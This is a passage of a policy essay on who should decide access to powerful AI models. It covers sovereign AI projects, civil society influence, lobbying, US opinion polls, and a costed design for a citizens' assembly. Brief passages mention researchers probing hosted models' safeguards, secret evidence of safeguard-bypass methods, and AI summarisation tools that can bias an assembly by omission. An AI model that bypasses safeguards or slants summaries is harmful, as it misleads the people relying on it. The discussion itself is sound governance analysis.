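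In the United Arab Emirates, giving the government a say over advanced AI would not give residents one. The country has its own family of models, Falcon, and money to improve them. One of its senior diplomats told Axios that strategic partners should help set controls on advanced AI rather than have them imposed. If the US government agreed, the Emirati government would gain a say. But the country's rulers are hereditary, and most of its residents are foreigners with no vote. Residents could not remove the people who decide what Falcon refuses to discuss or which ministry uses it to monitor them.

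Elected governments can also keep the public out. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani propose asking who pays for a public AI project, who controls it, and who decides its purpose. Spain's ALIA project does well on the question of who pays. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates it and uses a public supercomputer to train open language models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. A company would have little commercial reason to serve Basque speakers so well.

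ALIA's openness gives Spaniards some control, since a university or newspaper can examine and adapt the models. But a taxpayer in Bilbao who would have preferred a model for hospitals had no more say over ALIA than over any other item in the budget. That may be adequate, since parliaments approve thousands of such projects and nobody expects a separate vote on each. The case for more participation is stronger when a model is used to decide who gets a benefit or a school place, because people cannot easily opt out of those decisions.

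Cominassi and Bani use Italy to raise the question of what AI should be for. A government can pay for data centres and open data and still let a supplier decide what the system does. They want parties to put these choices to voters in the 2027 national elections in Italy and France. An election gives voters the equal say that a democratic decision needs, and it costs nothing extra. But voters choose between whole programmes, and few Italians will pick a party for its views on language models. An election could settle a broad direction, such as whether public computing power should go first to health and schools or to exporting companies. The new parliament would then have to write that priority into the budget and the contracts, or the supplier would still decide how the system is used.

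Anyone judging a sovereign AI project can look for a published budget and contract, a purpose that the legislature can change, and an outside body that may inspect the model and report freely. ALIA's openness helps with outside inspection. The public cannot inspect a defence model that a government builds with arms manufacturers, like the "fully sovereign" British one that BAE Systems and others are designing, so such a model will need a parliamentary committee with access to classified information.

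Even a model that met all these conditions would be accountable only to the citizens of one country. The June ban was an elected government's decision about foreigners. If Europe had a frontier developer, a Commission that citizens could hold to account might still withhold a dangerous model from Morocco or Chile. Moroccans would then be shut out as Europeans were in June, and would have the same reason to ask for a say.

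## Civil society and the public: gaining influence without controlling access

Most people affected by a decision about access don't control a model or have a ministry negotiating for them, so they can only try to influence the decision from outside, either directly or through organisations. The public can use its votes and spending, but hardly anyone has time to read a 200-page safety report. A digital rights group can pay someone to read it, although the group is unelected.

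### Whom civil society groups represent

An association of rural hospitals can speak for its members, because they pay for it and choose its leaders. Most groups that work on AI have no such constituency. They speak for a cause, such as privacy or preventing disasters, and people who share the cause can still disagree about what it requires. The 28 organisations that asked the White House in September to publish its review framework included both supporters and opponents of heavy regulation, so they probably disagree about what the rules should be.

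Groups also depend on funders. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in its Firefox browser. Many AI safety groups receive grants from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder can influence a group without giving orders, because the group may avoid positions that could jeopardize its funding. This doesn't make the groups' arguments wrong, but a ministry that meets with a few of them hasn't consulted the public.

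### Open, restricted, or the wrong question

Some groups want AI to be as open as possible. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) argues that openness is a path to long-term independence and can give people more agency over AI. Access Now also campaigns against government internet shutdowns, which gives it good reason to worry about depending on technology that others can switch off.

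Others want developers to withhold dangerous models. In September 2023, protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office objected to the company's release of model weights because such a release cannot be reversed. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

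A few critics think the argument over access misses the point. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, argues in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that the real issue is who holds power in an AI economy and whom they answer to. She points out that a handful of companies control the chips, cloud services, models and apps, but have few of the public duties that older communications companies had. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, complains that people argue too much about whether to embrace or restrict AI, and too little about who gets to shape it.

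The first two camps disagree partly about facts, such as how much a release adds to what criminals can already do. Better tests could narrow that disagreement, but they will not settle whether a hostile government or a criminal gang is the greater danger, and the camps differ on that too. Kornbluh is right that millions of people can use a model without gaining any power over its maker. But somebody must still decide whether to release the flaw-finding model, and Kornbluh also lists large AI companies limiting competitors' access to their platforms as a concern. A law that treated these companies like railways or telephone networks would have to regulate access, because it would have to specify whom they must serve.

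### What outsiders need to judge a release

Daly proposes that before signing an AI contract, schools and public agencies explain in everyday language which data the system relies on, who may use it, and who could switch the system off if it went wrong. The people affected would then have time to question the terms, and the school or agency would explain which concerns had changed the final agreement.

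The documents for a decision about access should include the test results, the baseline for comparison, and the proposed conditions for users. Outsiders also need to test the model themselves, because they cannot otherwise tell whether the developer chose easy tests. But a researcher who tries to get round a hosted model's safeguards may break the provider's terms and lose their account. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith safety research. Evaluators whom the companies appoint face less risk, but campaign groups cannot count on being appointed.

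In 2024, civil society groups had most of what they needed to contribute to a US decision on open weights. In February, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published detailed questions about whether the government should restrict them and gave the public 30 days to reply. It received more than 300 comments. In July, it recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights for the time being, and it published its reasons. Groups could also test the models because developers had already released them. But outsiders can do this testing only after a release that nobody can undo, so they would need earlier access to new models.

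Civil society groups had much less means of influencing the White House Accord of September 2026 before it was signed. Trump announced the agreement after a lunch with executives that lasted nearly two hours, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The next morning, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, revealed that the agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. Austin objects that all this happened in private meetings, without a public vote or a transparent process. A group of small hospitals could comment on the Accord only after the companies had signed it.

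### Money and meetings

Industry has far more money for politics than its critics do. Meta reported spending about $26 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, though this covered all its interests, not only AI. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation.

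One of its targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that he lost, though one defeat cannot show how much the spending mattered. Supporters of stricter rules have wealthy backers too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters could therefore hear both sides in advertisements partly funded by AI companies or their leaders.

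The European Union's AI Act is a rare case in which someone counted who met with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, examined 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the law. Companies and trade associations had 84 of these meetings, civil society groups had 12, and academics had one. Meeting with officials does not guarantee influence, and the companies did not get everything they wanted. But officials who meet with industry seven times as often as with civil society will probably know industry's objections much better than anyone else's.

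### What polls show about rules

Pollsters can reach people who will never attend such a meeting. The table below shows results from three surveys: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules; and a Fox News poll reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

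| Question, in substance | Sample and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down development? | Quinnipiac University Poll: 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Support 86 per cent, oppose 9 |
| Which of four options on the pace of AI is closest to your view? | The same | Stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 30 per cent; slow down, 47 |
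| Should review of advanced AI be required or voluntary? | AI Policy Institute: 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Required 65 per cent, voluntary 22 |
| Should the government or companies lead on standards? | The same | Government 62 per cent, companies 24 |
| Who should oversee AI? | Balara: 1,001 registered US voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Tech industry 28 per cent, state governments 26, Congress 24, president 11, no regulation about 10 |

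Each survey has a margin of error between 3 and 4.2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the large majorities. Members of both parties share these views. Kornbluh cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from autumn 2026 in which 80 per cent of Democratic voters and 61 per cent of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation of AI.

Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. Austin does not give the poll's wording, sample or date, which makes these figures harder to interpret. If the pollster asked about both pauses in one question, some people may have said yes only because they did not want a data centre nearby.

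Voters seem fairly sure that they want the government to steer AI, but not sure which part of it should. In a Fox News poll, states, Congress and the president together got 61 per cent, against 28 per cent for the industry, which is almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's 62 to 24. Fox News presented its result as evidence that voters don't know who should steer AI, since no answer got even 30 per cent, but the poll had split government into three answers.

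They have little faith in the government either. In another Fox News poll, 63 per cent doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). When AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults in late September which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Company leaders are trusted even less. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in them.

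Bores's new organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September. Gold reports that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires when the question is worded that way. "The public" could also mean Congress, a referendum or an assembly, so the poll supports public control in principle without showing how voters want it exercised. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

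### How wording changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute tested the effect of wording. It asked likely voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no rules specific to AI, and 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent.

Support also depends on cost. In a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, 37 per cent supported a data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed it. Nearly a third of the supporters withdrew their support if it would cost each household $5 a month, and only a third still supported it at $50, or about 12 per cent of all respondents. Opposition was much higher in the September Quinnipiac poll, where 72 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. Opinion had turned against data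 centres during the year, so wording does not explain the whole difference.

How a question presents foreign competition can also change the result. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, but the careful option did not mention any drawback. A Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

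Polls are still useful despite these differences. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI stayed between 59 and 78 per cent across the AI Policy Institute's eight wordings. An official can safely conclude that most Americans want binding rules, but should not base a policy on the exact figure from any one question.

### Why support for rules does not choose an access rule

Pollsters have mostly asked about regulation and the pace of development, and seldom about who should be able to use or download a model. The closest question was in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. According to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, 76 per cent of Democrats, 64 per cent of Republicans and 63 per cent of independents supported a formal review process before companies widely release models. But people who support a review may disagree about what should happen to a model that passes, or who should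 be allowed to use one that fails.

A safety standard is compatible with every form of access. If a model meets the standard, someone could want the developer to publish its weights, host the model for everyone, or limit it to vetted users. The table below uses invented figures to show how the 86 per cent who support independent standards might rank these options.

| Per cent of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
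|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Publish the weights | Host it for everyone | Vetted users only |
| 29 | Host it for everyone | Vetted users only | Publish the weights |
| 27 | Vetted users only | Publish the weights | Host it for everyone |

The 27 per cent in the last row might fear criminals most, but prefer free copies to everyone depending on one company. Publishing the weights beats hosting the model for everyone by 57 per cent to 29. Hosting for everyone beats vetted access by 59 to 27. But vetted access beats publishing by 56 to 30. A campaign group could therefore get a majority for any of the three rules by choosing which pair to ask about, without misreporting any answers.

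Real opinions may be more orderly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, mandatory standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21, and a temporary ban beat having no rules by 63 to 17. Standards also beat having no rules, by 78 to 8, so these answers fit a single ranking. A pollster could test whether this holds for access by telling people who would gain and who might be harmed, then asking them to rank the options for a specific model. Even then, many people would be answering a question they had never thought about.

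### Elections and consultations

The Democrats won a sweeping victory in the midterm elections of November 2026. Many candidates from both parties had campaigned against the expansion of AI. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, wants an AI regulator modelled on the agency that licenses nuclear power plants. The election has changed who will write any new AI law, and may have made such a law more likely.

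The midterm election did not give the new Congress clear instructions about access. Edwards-Levy (2026) reports in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* that the party's voters were united against Trump but split over which issues matter most. Elections are also too infrequent to affect a particular release. The government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both began and ended months before anyone voted.

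Consultations can address a specific question. The NTIA held one in 2024, when the government was considering limits on open weights, and recommended against such limits. The recommendation was a real result for the groups that had argued for openness, although nobody can tell whether officials would have made it anyway. An agency is free to disagree with most of the comments it receives, and people often dismiss consultations as being for show. A more basic limit is that someone must decide to hold one. US agencies generally have to invite comments before they adopt a binding regulation, but not before they ask a company to delay a model, and a company does not have to consult anyone about its own release.

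### Lawsuits

Lawsuits have changed how AI companies treat some of the people whose work they use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement compensated the authors but did not give them a say over who could use Anthropic's models.

A court can usually act only for someone who has suffered a particular injury or is about to suffer one. An author whose book was copied can meet this requirement more easily than a patient who fears that a future model will help someone break into a hospital. Even after a break-in, the patient would have to show which model the attacker used. Companies are in a better position to sue over access itself. *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds* reported that Anthropic went to court over the government's attempt to designate it a supply-chain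 risk. But a company that wins such a case protects its own freedom to sell, which may or may not be what the public wants.

### Local decisions on data centres

Residents have had the most visible success with data centres, because a company needs a permit to build one. In July 2026 New Orleans paused new projects, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). New York and Texas also stopped issuing permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. In that survey, 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since early spring.

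Residents can also bargain by threatening to refuse a data center. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans weakens when companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental effects. A town can therefore win lower bills or a quieter site.

A community that can refuse a data center cannot decide what the computers inside will do. The developer can build elsewhere, and a model that runs in Virginia is available to someone in New Orleans the same day. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI more expensive. But the providers would then choose which customers went without, and a small clinic would probably lose access before a bank did.

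### Customers and employees

Customers can put pressure on a company quickly when rivals offer a similar product. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department, which was in dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Many people switched to Anthropic's app, which overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store. Within days, OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to the agreement. YouGov (2026) also found in early March that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools.

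Consumer pressure works only on companies that need those consumers. A boycott would do little to a developer that gives its model weights away, and it would not affect copies people have already downloaded. People who are affected by a model but aren't its customers, such as patients, have no subscription to cancel. Customers may also want easier access to a model whose risks fall on other people, in which case their influence makes things worse for those people.

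Employees are harder to replace than customers, and they can learn of a decision before it is made. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Staff could similarly refuse to work on a release they thought reckless, or demand that small hospitals get a model sooner.

But employees do not represent the public either. The most effective staff protest at an AI company was probably the one that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the turmoil had put the sale at risk.

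## Running a public process on access, step by step

Customers, employees and campaigners can pressure a developer, and a developer or government can also ask the public to settle an access rule. A poll is not enough for this because it gives only a broad indication of how people might judge a proposal (Frazier, 2026, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*). An organiser who needs a written rule can choose from five main methods.

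| Method | Representativeness | Depth | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | High, though many people do not vote | Slight on any single issue | Years apart | Very high, but the state pays it anyway |
| Written consultation | Poor, since organised interests reply most | Detailed replies, little exchange between them | One to six months | Low |
| Stakeholder board | Covers the interests someone chose to include | High | Days, once it exists | Low to moderate |
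| Online opinion mapping | Whoever hears of it and has time | Shallow | Weeks | Low |
| Assembly chosen by sortition | Good, if the organisers select carefully | High | About six months, or weeks for a standing panel | Roughly half a million dollars to several million |

In online opinion mapping, people write short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes another approach, in which partner organisations hold local meetings following a common plan and someone combines the results. These meetings reach more people than a single assembly, but no one group has to weigh all the arguments and settle on a rule.

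An assembly is probably the best of these methods for a rule about a dangerous model. Few people have a considered opinion on the subject, and those who do often want access themselves or compete with someone who has it. A board of such people would be quicker and better informed, but patients would have little say. An organiser could also combine the methods, using opinion mapping to collect concerns and a stakeholder board to check facts, and leaving the decision to the assembly.

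Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model keeps the weights private and asks an assembly of 100 people to decide who may use the model.

### Writing the remit

The remit is the question the assembly must answer, with the limits on its answer. If the company asks how AI should benefit everyone, it will get an answer so general that it could hardly break it. If it asks whether applicants should supply two documents or three, it has already made the important decisions itself. A workable remit might be:

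> Who may use the model to find flaws in software, what must they show, and what can they do if the company refuses them? The rules must comply with the law and allow a decision on ordinary applications within ten working days.

This remit rules out both publishing the weights and withholding the model entirely. The company may have good reasons for that, but it should state them and let the assembly object. It should also show a draft of the remit to hospitals, software volunteers and its critics, who will notice if the wording favours one answer.

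Some questions do not suit an assembly. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but not at diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions. So engineers should estimate how much damage a criminal could do with the model, and the assembly should decide how much of that risk is worth taking to let more volunteers in.

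### Deciding how much power the result will have

The company must say what it will do with the result before it sends any invitations. Otherwise it can call a result it likes binding and one it dislikes advisory. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six democracy levels, inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control also shifts gradually from one decision-maker to another. The table applies these levels to the rule on who may use the flaw-finding model.

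| Level | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes it alone. |
| 1 | An assembly makes recommendations, and the company writes the rule as it sees fit. |
| 2 | The assembly writes the full rule. It takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| 3 | The assembly's rule takes effect, and the company cannot veto it unless it proves illegal or technically impossible. |
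| 4 | The same, and a new assembly meets automatically when a stated event occurs, such as a new model passing a certain hacking test. |
| 5 | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when assemblies meet, what they decide and how they work. |

Up to level 3, the company can avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking the question. Level 4 removes that option, so it is a bigger step for access decisions than its place in the table suggests. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, or accept a binding result for a limited time, such as two years.

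Ovadya and colleagues list questions to help an authority choose its level. For this rule, several answers favour handing over more power: third parties bear much of the risk, outsiders may distrust the company whatever it decides, and powerful groups disagree. Legal obstacles and a need for emergency responses favour handing over less. Level 2 seems reasonable for a first attempt. The company could promise that its board will veto a rule only within 30 days and only because the rule is illegal, unworkable or dangerous in the light of new evidence. A veto for any other reason would visibly break that promise.

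### Setting the constituency and recruiting members

The easiest constituency for a company to reach is its customers, because it already has their addresses, but they are not the people most at risk. In this example the constituency is everyone aged 16 or over who lives in the developer's country, whether or not they are citizens. That leaves out people abroad who depend on the same software. The company excludes them because it has no way to hold a fair lottery worldwide, and it should publish that reason. It can invite foreign hospitals to give evidence, though this gives them less say than a vote would.

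An open call for volunteers would attract people who already care about AI, so the organisers write to 10,000 random addresses and assume that 5 per cent will agree to take part. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the British Parliament commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 6 per cent responded positively. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, started with 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, for a Swiss assembly on AI. The assembly had 40 members, according to the center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

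The people who accept will not be typical of the population. The next table assumes that 40 per cent of the population has a university degree, and that 8 per cent of graduates and 3 per cent of others accept.

| | Graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Volunteers | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| Members, by a simple draw (average) | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Members, by a draw with quotas | 40 | 60 | 100 |

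With quotas, the organisers draw 40 of the 320 graduates and 60 of the 180 others. A graduate who gets a letter then has a 0.08 × 40/320 = 1 per cent chance of becoming a member, and anyone else has a 0.03 × 60/180 = 1 per cent chance. The quotas make the chances equal again despite the different response rates. The organisers would do the same for age, sex, region and attitude to AI.

Quotas cannot make the volunteers in each category resemble the people who ignored the invitation letter. Some people, such as a nurse who works weekends, may want to come but be unable to. Paying members and providing childcare bring in some of them, and a few reserve members can replace those who drop out.

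### What 100 people can represent

A random sample differs from the population by chance. If a share *p* of *n* people sampled supports a rule, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 of every 100 samples will be within this margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, as in this table.

| Size of a simple random panel | Margin of error | Chance that a group with 2 per cent of the population has no member |
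|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 45 per cent |
| 100 | 10 points | 13 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3 points | Practically zero |

The last column is the product of each member's chance of being from outside the group. For a panel of 100, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If the group is patients who need hospital treatment every week, the panel has about a one in eight chance of deciding on hospital security without any of them.

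Reserving two of the 100 places for such patients guarantees their presence and keeps everyone's chance of selection equal, because two places is exactly their share. But two people can easily feel isolated, and one may fall ill. If the organisers reserve six places instead, each patient has three times the chance of selection that strict proportion would give, while everyone else shares 94 places instead of 98. In a close vote, the four extra patients could decide the result.

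Brighouse and Fleurbaey think influence should be proportional to stakes, and anyone who agrees may consider this fair. Someone who insists on equal votes could let the four extra patients join the discussion but not vote. Either way, the organisers should announce the choice before the draw, because otherwise every group with a grievance will ask for places too.

### Informing the members

The assembly's members need to know what the model can do, what existing tools can do, who has misused similar models, and how much a restriction would hinder defenders. The company has most of this information and has a stake in how it is presented. If the company also writes the briefing and picks the speakers, the members will probably come to sincerely agree with its conclusion.

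A better arrangement is an advisory group with equal numbers of people who favour wide access and people who favour narrow access. Both sides check every briefing, and where they cannot agree on a fact, the briefing gives both versions. Members also choose some of the witnesses. They should hear from the company's engineers, who know which rules are practical, and also from a volunteer whom an existing programme refused and a hospital that criminals have attacked.

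Briefings can be much longer than a weekend. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose a few sets of principles for AI models, and a company would have to adopt one set to win federal contracts. Three months of preparation would make the members very well informed, but it would deter almost anyone who could not leave a job.

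### Deliberating and deciding

Members work at tables of about eight, each with a facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking over. Members change tables so that cliques don't form. The most common failure at this stage is to spend three weekends listening and then write everything on the last afternoon, which produces a list of wishes that nobody has checked for conflicts.

Trying draft rules on invented applicants helps members catch results they didn't intend. One applicant might be a student with no employer who maintains a program that millions use, and another a testing firm whose founder has an old conviction for hacking. If a draft refuses the student and admits the firm, the members can consider whether they meant it to.

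The members then vote by secret ballot. With 100 members, a narrow majority is weak evidence of what the population would think after the same discussion. If 55 vote for a rule, the margin of error is about 10 points, which gives a range of roughly 45 to 65 per cent. The organisers might require 60 votes, the smallest number that puts the whole range above half. This calculation ignores any difference between volunteers and other people, which could be larger than the margin of error.

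A high threshold also makes deadlock more likely, and the company would gain from a deadlock if its own rule then stayed in force. The organisers should set a temporary fallback that neither camp much likes, such as access only for makers of widely used software, and hold a second vote after three months. They should also say in advance how they will count votes on three or more options. If members rank the options, everyone can see whether one option beats each of the others, and nobody can engineer a result by choosing which pair to put to the vote.

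### Publishing, replying and reviewing

The assembly publishes its own report, which includes the text of the rules, the number of votes for each, the losing side's arguments, and the evidence, except for dangerous details. If the company writes the report, it can turn a condition into a suggestion by changing a few words.

The company must then reply to each rule by a fixed date. It should say which rules it accepts and when they take effect, and give the ground and evidence for each veto. The assembly's members could then meet online to question an executive. The deadline is even more important at level 1, where the reply is almost the only thing that prevents the company from ignoring the result.

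Six months after the rules take effect, some of the assembly's members return, joined by newly drawn members. They review how many applicants of each kind the company admitted and refused, what misuse it found and whether it kept its promises. Xiyue considers such reviews a natural task for assemblies because they compare an institution's conduct with norms the public has already set. Reviews often fail because nobody has paid for them, so the original budget should cover them.

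### Schedule and budget

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Write the remit, announce the power of the result, appoint an independent organiser and the advisory group |
| 5–10 | Send invitations, collect replies, select members |
| 11–12 | Check and send out the briefing |
| 13 | First weekend: the model and existing tools |
| 15 | Second weekend: witnesses |
| 17 | Third weekend: drafting rules and trying them on invented applicants |
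| 19 | Fourth weekend: final changes and votes |
| 20 | Publish |
| 24 | The company replies |
| 26 | The rules take effect |
| 52 | Review |

The prices below are invented, but the total is realistic. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or £4,800 per member. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met for seven long weekends, cost about €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 per member.

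| Item | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations and selection | 10,000 × $3, plus $40,000 for staff | 70,000 |
| Members' pay | 100 × 8 days × $200 | 160,000 |
| Travel, hotels, meals, childcare | 100 × 4 weekends × $700 | 280,000 |
| Venue | 4 × $30,000 | 120,000 |
| Facilitators | 12 × 10 days × $800 | 96,000 |
| Organising staff | | 250,000 |
| Briefing, witnesses, independent tests | | 120,000 |
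| Outside observer | | 60,000 |
| Review | | 100,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,256,000** |

This is a little over 1 per cent of the usage credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing, so a large developer should be able to afford it. A small open-weight developer might not, but could share an assembly with others. With 1,000 members, pay, travel and facilitators alone would cost about $5.4 million, up from $536,000. The smaller margin of error would rarely be worth that much, especially as a better briefing would cost far less.

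### Whether the process deserves its power

The democracy level describes how much power an authority hands over, not how good the process is. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes level 4 decisions on individual posts, according to Ovadya and colleagues, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. They propose a democratic system card, a form for describing and assessing a process by 13 tests. The tests appear below as questions about the assembly on the flaw-finding model.

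| Group | Test | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Process quality | Representation | Do the members resemble the population, both when they draft and when they vote? |
| | Informedness | Did they hear from patients, volunteers and independent experts as well as the company? |
| | Deliberation | Did they have the time and help to reconsider their first opinions? |
| | Substantiveness | Could the company's staff apply the rules tomorrow? |
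| | Robustness | Would the process survive lobbying, dropouts or a false claim of fraud? |
| | Legibility | Can an outsider find, understand and check how the members reached the result? |
| Delegation | Integration | Will the department that vets applicants actually use the rules? |
| | Ability to bind | Does a contract or charter stop the company from changing its mind? |
| | Commitment | Has the company promised in public to carry out the result? |
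| Trust | Awareness | Do people know that the assembly exists? |
| | Participation | Are those who receive a letter willing and able to come? |
| | Accountability | Can someone outside expose or punish a broken promise? |
| | Buy-in | Do the public, hospitals and software makers accept the process? |

Whoever completes the card then judges the highest level at which the process could safely operate. An assembly that lobbyists can easily mislead should not make binding decisions, because nobody could correct its mistakes. The process in the example does fairly well on quality. Its weakest point is its ability to bind the company, since a new board could drop the company's promise. For the process to reach level 3, the company would need to write the promise into its charter or sign a contract that an outside body can enforce.

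The card has no pass mark and no fixed weights for its tests. This is sensible, because a minor rule needs less scrutiny than one about attacks on power grids. But a company that grades itself can be generous, so an outside observer should complete and publish the card. Ovadya and colleagues also recommend separating the body that runs the process from the authority that commissions it, which makes fraud harder and lets organisers carry improvements from one client to the next.

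### When releases come faster than assemblies

The schedule takes 26 weeks, about as long as the defenders' head start. An assembly that starts work when a company announces a model would usually be too late, because an open-weight model would catch up at about the time the rules were ready.

A public process on access can start earlier if its rules refer to abilities instead of products. Members might decide in January who may use any model that can take over a simulated company network by itself, and the rules would take effect on the day a model first does so. The members will not foresee everything, so the rules should expire after a year or two.

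A standing panel can handle unexpected cases quickly. Its members would already know the subject, so they could consider a case over one weekend, perhaps three weeks after receiving it. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for the UK. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also suggests parallel juries for different parts of the problem, such as safety and economic change, with a further jury to resolve conflicts between them. But members of a permanent panel gradually become insiders whom companies can identify and court. Replacing half of them every year limits this, although each new group needs training.

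Real emergencies leave no time for even a weekend of deliberation. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits on emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them. The assembly might, for example, allow the company to suspend a group of users for 14 days, after which the suspension would end unless the standing panel renewed it.

### Secret and dangerous evidence

An assembly may need to consider evidence that would help criminals, such as a working method for bypassing the model's safeguards. A written summary is usually enough, provided members have reason to trust whoever wrote it, because most decisions don't depend on the details. For example, members might need to know that the model broke into seven of ten test networks, but not which commands it used.

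The organisers could provide that through a cleared panel. They would draw twelve members by lot, security-check them and let them read the full evidence with an independent expert. The twelve would then tell the other 88 whether the summary was fair, without revealing the secrets. Ordinary people already hear secret evidence in closed court as jurors in some terrorism trials.

But security checks tend to exclude people with criminal records or close relatives abroad, and they can take months. The cleared group will therefore be less representative than the assembly, which is a good reason to let it check evidence but not vote separately. If a government refuses to clear anyone, the assembly should record which claims it could not check, and its rules on those points should expire sooner.

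### Organisers and AI tools that steer the result

People who run an assembly can influence it without lying, because they choose the order of speakers, the length of each session and which suggestions members discuss. Independent organisers, published recordings and members' right to change the agenda all make this harder. Keeping members' names private until the vote also makes it harder for lobbyists to approach them.

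AI tools add another way to steer the process. Assemblies usually have only tens or hundreds of members, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI tools as a remedy because they can sort comments from a much larger public. But when members read only a tool's summary of those comments, they miss whatever it leaves out. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to understate the world's moral diversity. The conflict of interest is worse if the tool belongs to the company whose access rule is being discussed.

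Organisers can test a summary by having people read a random sample of the comments. If 5 per cent of all comments make a certain point, a sample of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so readers will probably notice if the summary omits that point. Using tools from two unrelated developers also helps. The members should still write the rules themselves, because they must be able to explain every sentence.

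### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

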